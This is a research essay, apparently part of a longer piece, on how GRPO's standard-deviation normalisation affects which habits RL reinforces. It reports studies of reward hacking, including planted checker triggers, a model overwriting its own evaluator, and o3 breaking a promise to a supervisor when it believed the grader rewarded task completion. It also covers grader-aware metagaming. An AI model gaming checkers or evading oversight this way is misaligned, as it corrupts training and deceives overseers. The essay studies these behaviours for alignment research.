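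Assuming that a habit adds the same number of percentage points to every prompt's success rate is convenient, but it often overstates the habit's effect on hard prompts. If the habit instead multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, it raises a success rate of 50% to 60% but one of 1% only to about 1.5%. The hard prompt then reinforces the habit about 5% as much as the 50% prompt does under the mean-only rule, 7% as much with division by the standard deviation in groups of eight, and 24% as much with that division in very large groups. Under either rule, most of the reinforcement comes from the 50% prompt.

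A habit that appears in every sample has no covariance with reward, because there are no samples without it to compare. Training therefore does not directly reinforce it, however much it helps. If a model thought about its grader in every answer, rewarding the answers would neither strengthen nor weaken that habit directly, although updates that reinforce or weaken other habits could still change it through shared parameters.

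A policy pursuing its signed advantage would place these same weights on its own chance of success. The division would therefore strengthen a habit of double-checking in the proportions that such a policy would choose, even if the model had no information about sibling responses. The two policies could still behave differently, because a reinforcement-seeking policy would double-check where the stake justified it, while a habit appears wherever the prompt triggers it, even where it does no good.

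Chance can also strengthen a useless habit that happens to appear in a successful answer. Over many groups these accidents average out, but the effects of early ones can last. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates a policy with three possible actions, two of which earn the same high reward. Runs that start with those two equally likely end up favouring different ones, because whichever the policy samples more often early on becomes more likely to be sampled again. The simulation doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing would make the steps from lone successes relatively larger, so early luck on hard prompts would probably matter somewhat more.

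### Reward-seeking as one more habit

*Physics of RL* (2026) treats reasoning about reward as a habit of this kind and models mathematically when it would spread. For each sample in the model, the policy either reasons about how to get reward or uses "local" skills suited to the task. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with use. Progress in one training environment also partly carries over to others.

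In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful and the local skill doesn't improve too quickly, or if reward-seeking improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments helps reward-seeking when it transfers between them at least as well as local skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over. In the simulations, this relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

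This makes Turner's caveat about broad curricula more precise, but it isn't evidence that real training crosses the threshold. The model assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does nothing for samples that reason about reward, an assumption its author calls "probably pretty unrealistic". A commenter objected that the model also leaves out how hard it is to learn a skill. If reasoning about reward only works by drawing on local skills, improving those skills directly may be easier. The commenter also noted that arithmetic is useful across many environments without being reward-seeking. As evidence that the question matters in practice, *Physics of RL* cites reward-seeking reasoning that emerged in actual training without anyone deliberately creating it.

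The division is easy to add to this model, although *Physics of RL* doesn't cover it. Within one environment, it multiplies the average update to the habit and to both skills by the same factor, so it changes the speed of training but not which approach wins. The same is true across many environments if their pass rates are always equal. The division can change which approach wins only when pass rates differ, because it then weights some environments more heavily than others.

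Suppose a policy reasons about reward in 10% of its samples on each of seven prompts, and a single parameter controls how often it does so on all seven. This habit raises the success rate from 1% to 6% on one hard prompt and lowers it from 50% to 49% on each of the other six. Under the mean-only rule, training weakens the habit, because it gains five points on the hard prompt and loses six across the others. With division by the standard deviation, in groups of eight, the five points on the hard prompt count as much as about 7 points on the others, and in very large groups as much as about 21. Training then strengthens the habit even though it lowers the average pass rate. If there were ten 50% prompts instead of six, training with groups of eight would weaken the habit too.

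The habit in this example need not be about reward to spread. An honest technique that helps on hard problems but hurts on ordinary ones would spread for the same reason. A general habit may be favored if it helps on many hard prompts, where the model has no other reliable technique. But the division reduces the relative influence of a habit that helps only on prompts of medium difficulty, however general it is.

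### Passes that the model didn't earn

Training strengthens a habit according to how it covaries with the checker's verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. Suppose again that the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, and that the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. About half of the passes are then wrong answers, and in a group of eight, each pass has an 87% chance of being the only one. If the model solves the prompt half the time, only about 1% of its passes are wrong answers.

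The 87% assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) tests that assumption with groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5 models. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the resulting within-group correlation as 0.53 in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, but note that shared prompt difficulty may explain part of it. If wrong acceptances cluster in the same way, an undeserved pass would more often share its group with other passes and receive a smaller advantage. But the original study's audit method detects correct answers that the checker rejects, so the 0.53 correlation may not apply to wrong answers that it accepts.

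Random mistakes by the checker do less harm than the share of undeserved passes suggests. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers regardless of what they contain, a habit's covariance with the verdict is 99% of its covariance with true success. The mistakes add noise, but on average they don't favour any bad habit. The division makes them more harmful on this prompt because the extra passes raise the standard deviation. The push on a useful habit falls by about 30% in very large groups and about 2% in groups of eight.

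This effect might help explain why, in experiments, wrongly accepting answers does more damage than wrongly rejecting them. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and added errors to the checker. Average accuracy on six benchmarks, over three seeds, was 48.4% with a clean checker, 47.8% when the checker rejected 10% of correct answers and 46.8% when it accepted 10% of wrong ones. In code-generation experiments summarized by Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues also found wrong acceptances more harmful when they held the combined error rate fixed. On hard prompts, wrong acceptances raise the standard deviation and wrong rejections lower it, so the division would produce a difference in this direction. On easy prompts, it would do the reverse. Neither comparison varied the division, so this explanation is a guess.

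Mistakes that the model can trigger are more dangerous, because they create a real covariance between a bad habit and the verdict. Suppose 10% of samples contain a trick that gets 5% of wrong answers accepted. The trick adds almost five points to the pass rate on a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, but only 2.5 points on one that it solves half the time, since only half the answers there are wrong. Even under the mean-only rule, the hard prompt therefore reinforces the trick about twice as strongly. Dividing by the standard deviation raises that ratio to 2.8 in groups of eight and about 8 in very large groups.

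Tasks that the model can't solve honestly are the extreme case. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model that can complete 80% of tasks properly and a hack that always passes. If the hack is rare enough at the start, the policy first learns to do the tasks properly. With further training it shifts to hacking, because hacking is the only way left to earn more reward.

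We can see why by considering the prompts in those tasks separately. On the solvable prompts, proper solutions eventually pass every time, so every sample in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are zero, and hacking gains nothing. On the rest, only hacks pass. If 1% of samples hack, the division gives such a prompt 1.4 times the weight of one that half the samples pass when groups have eight samples, and 5 times when groups are very large. The mean-only rule weights the two prompts equally.

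### What experiments on reward hacking have found

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted tricks of this kind by training models with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing a chosen piece of text, the trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the trigger was "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it was "Certainly". The models didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The loss of accuracy tracked the trigger's initial frequency times its average advantage. That product is a covariance, so the result fits the general form of the calculation above, though the paper may measure the advantage against true correctness instead of the faulty verdict.

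Models also find tricks that nobody planted. According to Gupta and Joshi, Li and colleagues trained on MATH with a language model as the judge, and 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Helff and colleagues trained models to find logical rules, but the checker tested only the predicted labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels without finding a rule.

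Wu and Tang let the model overwrite its own evaluator. The model's early attempts to hack it failed and it backed off, but it later tried again and succeeded, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. For one small model, Phi-4-mini, the hacking rate reached 99.9% and true accuracy fell to 1.2%.

The covariance argument predicts the most hacking when legitimate reward is scarce, with or without the division. An opportunity to cheat doesn't always lead to cheating, though. Zhang trained a model on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but held-out accuracy barely changed, and undeserved passes didn't become more common over 800 steps. The model apparently had no consistent way to produce programs that exploited the gaps in the tests.

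*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the division itself. The researchers worry about lucky guesses that are the only success in their group. Their main example is a multiple-choice question with four options and 16 samples. A model guessing on that question would get four of the 16 right on average, and exactly one right only about 5% of the time. The concern fits questions with more possible answers better. About 24% of the MATH training problems have a whole number between −10 and 10 as the answer, so a random guess in that range is right 4.8% of the time. If a model only guessed this way, almost half of its correct answers would be the only one in their group of 16.

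However, they overstate the general risk. They claim that picking at random from the ten most common MATH answers would score 20.6%, but 20.6% is the share of problems whose answer is one of those ten. A random pick would be right only about 2% of the time.

Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every success the same advantage and scales the penalties so that each group's advantages still sum to zero. This is the mean-only advantage divided by the group's failure rate, so easy prompts get the most weight, the reverse of MaxRL. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with each rule, using 16 samples per prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four tests with small answer sets and on all eight tests.

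| Rule | Small answer sets | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.5 | 34.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 38.6 | 34.2 |
| RLOO | 39.5 | 34.8 |
| SignBalance | 43.1 | 36.6 |

The division was probably not the main reason that training rewarded guesses. Dr. GRPO and RLOO do not divide by the standard deviation, yet both gained much less than SignBalance. Dr. GRPO gained almost nothing and RLOO about one point. With a 3-billion-parameter model on a different set of tests, Dr. GRPO scored slightly below GRPO and RLOO slightly above it. SignBalance's gain may come from giving hard prompts less weight than even the mean-only rule does, and some of it may be noise. Its six-point lead over GRPO on SAT-Math is probably only four questions, since all the scores on that test are multiples of 1/64. SignBalance also scored three points below GRPO on MATH-500.

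None of these experiments shows how much the division contributes to reward hacking through false passes. Gupta and Joshi's survey names no study that varies the divisor while tracking false passes, and they list the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under group-relative training as the field's largest gap. The Dark Room experiments isolated the division, but the problem came from a small second reward, not from false passes. A test would need to train the same model with a group divisor, a batch divisor and no divisor, on tasks of varying difficulty with a known loophole, and count how often each trained model used the loophole on each task.

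## What a model would need to know and control, and whether models do

A model can put extra effort into very hard and very easy prompts out of trained habit, without knowing anything about its training. To do so in pursuit of reinforcement, it would have to know roughly how training treats its answers and how likely it is to succeed. It would also have to be able to change that likelihood by adjusting its effort.

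### Reasoning about the grader

Some models do reason about how they are graded. In September 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, documented reward-seeking reasoning that had emerged in training without anyone deliberately introducing it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracked such reasoning during part of the training of o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the task's scenario. The transcripts include reasoning about whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code, and about which answer will "maximize final reward".

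This reasoning became more common during training on tests of both capability and alignment. It also rose in an environment where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't mentioning graders more often just because it was writing more. But *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical essay, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

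Transcripts are weak evidence because a model can write about its grader without acting on what it writes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests whether a model's beliefs about its grader change its behavior. The researchers trained two copies of the same o3 checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. With a late checkpoint, the copy taught that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy broke it 9% of the time. With an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

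The paper also cites Anthropic's findings about reasoning that models don't write out. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs of grader awareness, although neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

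This is fairly strong evidence that some models take account of a grader, but not that they take account of advantages. In the transcripts OpenAI quotes, models discuss hidden tests, monitors, scores and grades, but never mention a group average or other answers to the same prompt. The invented documents changed the model's beliefs about what the grader favored, but not any beliefs about how rewards become updates. A reinforcement-seeking model would also try to satisfy the grader, so these results aren't evidence against one, but they give no reason to think a model is reinforcement-seeking rather than an ordinary reward-seeker.

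The gap isn't surprising. A model can find traces of the grader while it works, such as a test file or the wording of a task, but the trainer computes the advantage only after the answer is finished, using seven or more other answers that the model never sees. GRPO's formula is public, so it could have been in the model's pretraining data. The model would still have to guess whether its own developer divides by the group's standard deviation, because developers differ on this.

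### Predicting success

The stake on a prompt depends on the pass rate, so a policy that pursues its signed advantage also needs to know how often it succeeds. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve. Overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models did not show this trend.

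Making estimates during the work doesn't reliably help. In a second test, on software problems that take many steps, Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so at first they got better at telling the two apart, but they ended up worse at it than when they started.

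A frontier model was also overconfident on open research problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had the model estimate its chances of solving open conjectures in geometry. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved 9 of 87, or 10.3%. The estimates were better at ranking the conjectures, with a solved one rated higher than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

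A model needs more than a good ranking here, because the stake is lowest at a pass rate of 0.5 and rises in both directions. For two of the study's confidence bands, the table shows the average stake in a group of eight, calculated first from the model's estimate and then from the share of problems it solved. The calculation assumes every problem in a band has the band's solve rate.

| Average estimate | Share solved | Stake implied by the estimate | Stake implied by the share solved |
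|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 0.048 | 1.86 | 2.48 |
| 0.825 | 0.375 | 2.15 | 1.90 |

The model would reverse the priorities. It would treat the problems it almost never solves as ones it solves half the time, where a success matters least, and give more weight to the ones it solves about a third of the time. The upper band has only eight problems, so the exact figures mean little, but any model this overconfident on hard problems would make the same mistake.

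On easy questions, models may err in the opposite direction. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions where an estimate within 20 years counted as correct, models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. They were stating confidence in answers already given, not forecasting success. If forecasts had the same error, a model would estimate the stake at about 2.12 when it was 2.38, and would take slightly less care than its aim required.

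There is no strong reason to expect training to fix this on its own. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill, based on a description of the task, was a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance. A policy might not need an explicit estimate if it had learned which kinds of prompt usually go well, but it would then be hard to distinguish from a policy with habits that those prompts trigger.

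### Adjusting effort

Models can use their estimated chance of success to decide whether to attempt a task. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying \$1 for success and costing \$1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but poor because those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, while GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly all of them. However, accepting or declining a contract is a very coarse way to control effort, and the researchers stated the payoffs in the prompt.

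A model may also work hard to get what it identifies as reward. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the model is told to give one kind of number but gets a hint that another kind earns reward. The late o3 checkpoint often followed the hint, even when that meant decoding it from Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, by reasoning alone.

Whether extra reasoning raises the chance of success can also change during training. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how little of its reasoning a model needs in order to earn its reward. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model began to exploit a loophole, it needed much less of its reasoning. A model trained with GRPO that didn't cheat came to need more of its reasoning as training went on. The cheating model's drop appeared under both GRPO and RLOO. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation,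 so the division isn't needed to explain the drop.

Reasoning length alone is therefore poor evidence about a model's aims. Suppose a model checks easy answers repeatedly and gives up early on hard problems. The repeated checking could come from a policy that pursues its signed advantage and tries to avoid being the one failure in its group. But a reward-seeking policy would do the same if extra tokens carried no penalty and one more check helped even slightly, and so would a model with a checking habit that raised its reward on other prompts. Giving up early could come from a reward-seeking policy when more reasoning rarely turns a failure into a success, or from a length penalty. Redwood Research makes the related point that when work is hard to check, length penalties and poor oversight can make low effort the best strategy for a fitness-seeker.

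If a model spent more tokens on very hard and very easy prompts than on middling ones, that wouldn't show whether it was pursuing a goal, because training that divides advantages by the standard deviation selects for this pattern even in a policy with no goals.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

A proposed experiment would train two copies of one model, one with division by the group's standard deviation and one with the mean-only rule. Both copies would get the same prompts, except that each prompt would truthfully describe the rule in use. The predictions come from the formulas for the stake. Groups of 64 would be better than groups of eight, because the stake at a pass rate of 0.05 is about 2.2 times the stake at 0.5 with groups of 64, but only 1.33 times with groups of eight.

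The test prompts should form three sets with pass rates near 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, measured by sampling many answers to each prompt. Extra reasoning should also raise the pass rate by the same amount in each set. Otherwise, a reward-seeking policy could favour one set simply because effort helps more there. To match the sets, the experimenter would cap the reasoning at several lengths and keep prompts on which the same number of extra tokens adds the same number of percentage points. Pass rates near 0.95 can rise only slightly, and confirming a rise from 0.95 to 0.97 would take well over a thousand answers at each length, pooled across prompts.

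Each reasoning token needs a fixed penalty, which the trainer has to subtract after computing the advantages so that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't rescale it. The trainer should also set the penalty separately for each rule, so that both copies use about the same number of reasoning tokens on the prompts with a pass rate of 0.5. Otherwise the larger advantages under the division would make the penalty relatively smaller on every prompt.

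Comparing the two trained copies would show whether the division changes effort, but not why, since a habit and a pursuit of signed advantage lead to the same allocation. To distinguish them, the experimenter tells the mean-only copy that the next batch will use the division, records its answers to that batch before any update, and then trains on them with the division as announced. A model that pursues its advantage can change its allocation in that batch, before training could have changed a habit.

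With the division in force, the experimenter makes a second true announcement, that a success on certain prompts now earns 2 points instead of 1. A reward-seeking policy should work harder on those prompts, but a policy that pursues its advantage should not. The division cancels any factor that multiplies all the rewards on a prompt, so the advantage is the same as before.

| View | After training with the division | On hearing of a switch to the division | On hearing that rewards double, with the division in force |
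|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Equal effort at all three pass rates | No change | More effort on those prompts |
| Signed advantage | More effort at 0.05 and 0.95 than at 0.5 | Effort shifts towards 0.05 and 0.95 | No change |
| Positive reinforcement only | Most effort at 0.05, least at 0.95 | Effort at both ends rises relative to 0.5, in the same order | No change |
| Habits alone | More effort at 0.05 and 0.95 than at 0.5 | No change until updates arrive | No change, even after updates |

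The clearest sign of a signed-advantage policy would be extra care on nearly certain prompts as soon as it heard of the switch. A policy that sought only positive reinforcement would still put the least effort into those prompts. The first column is less reliable than the other two for a reward-seeking policy, because training with the division would also keep reinforcing habits that shift its effort towards both ends.

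All of this depends on the model believing what it is told. Redwood Research thinks developers could redirect a fitness-seeker just by describing a new reward function, provided they had a record of honest descriptions. The o3 checkpoint in the toy environment trusted its testers much less than that. When told that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint, it sometimes concluded that this was a bluff. The environment's author adds that nearly any mention of reward set off very long reasoning about what the testers really wanted, which would also inflate the token counts. To account for this, the experimenter could also announce a true but irrelevant change, such as a new random seed, and look only at shifts in effort *between* pass rates. The experimenter could instead convey the rule through training documents, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*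 did for grader preferences, except that these documents would be true.

If the announcements did not change the model's behavior, the model might still be pursuing reinforcement but misjudging its pass rates. *Blind Spots* (2026) describes a method that could check this, which averages five estimates of success for each task and compares the average with the success rate over repeated attempts. The experimenter could also put the measured pass rate in the prompt. A model that regards its siblings as exact copies would be harder to detect, because it would expect no gain from effort under either rule.

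The model's written reasoning would help to interpret a positive result. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) has a second model record separately whether the reasoning mentions a grader, treats the grader as a reason to act, or suspects a test. The experiment described here would also need a category for reasoning about sibling answers or the size of the update. Even then, a shift towards the easiest and hardest prompts would show what the model was pursuing but not why, because a schemer that wanted to protect its current tendencies from training might also pursue a high advantage.
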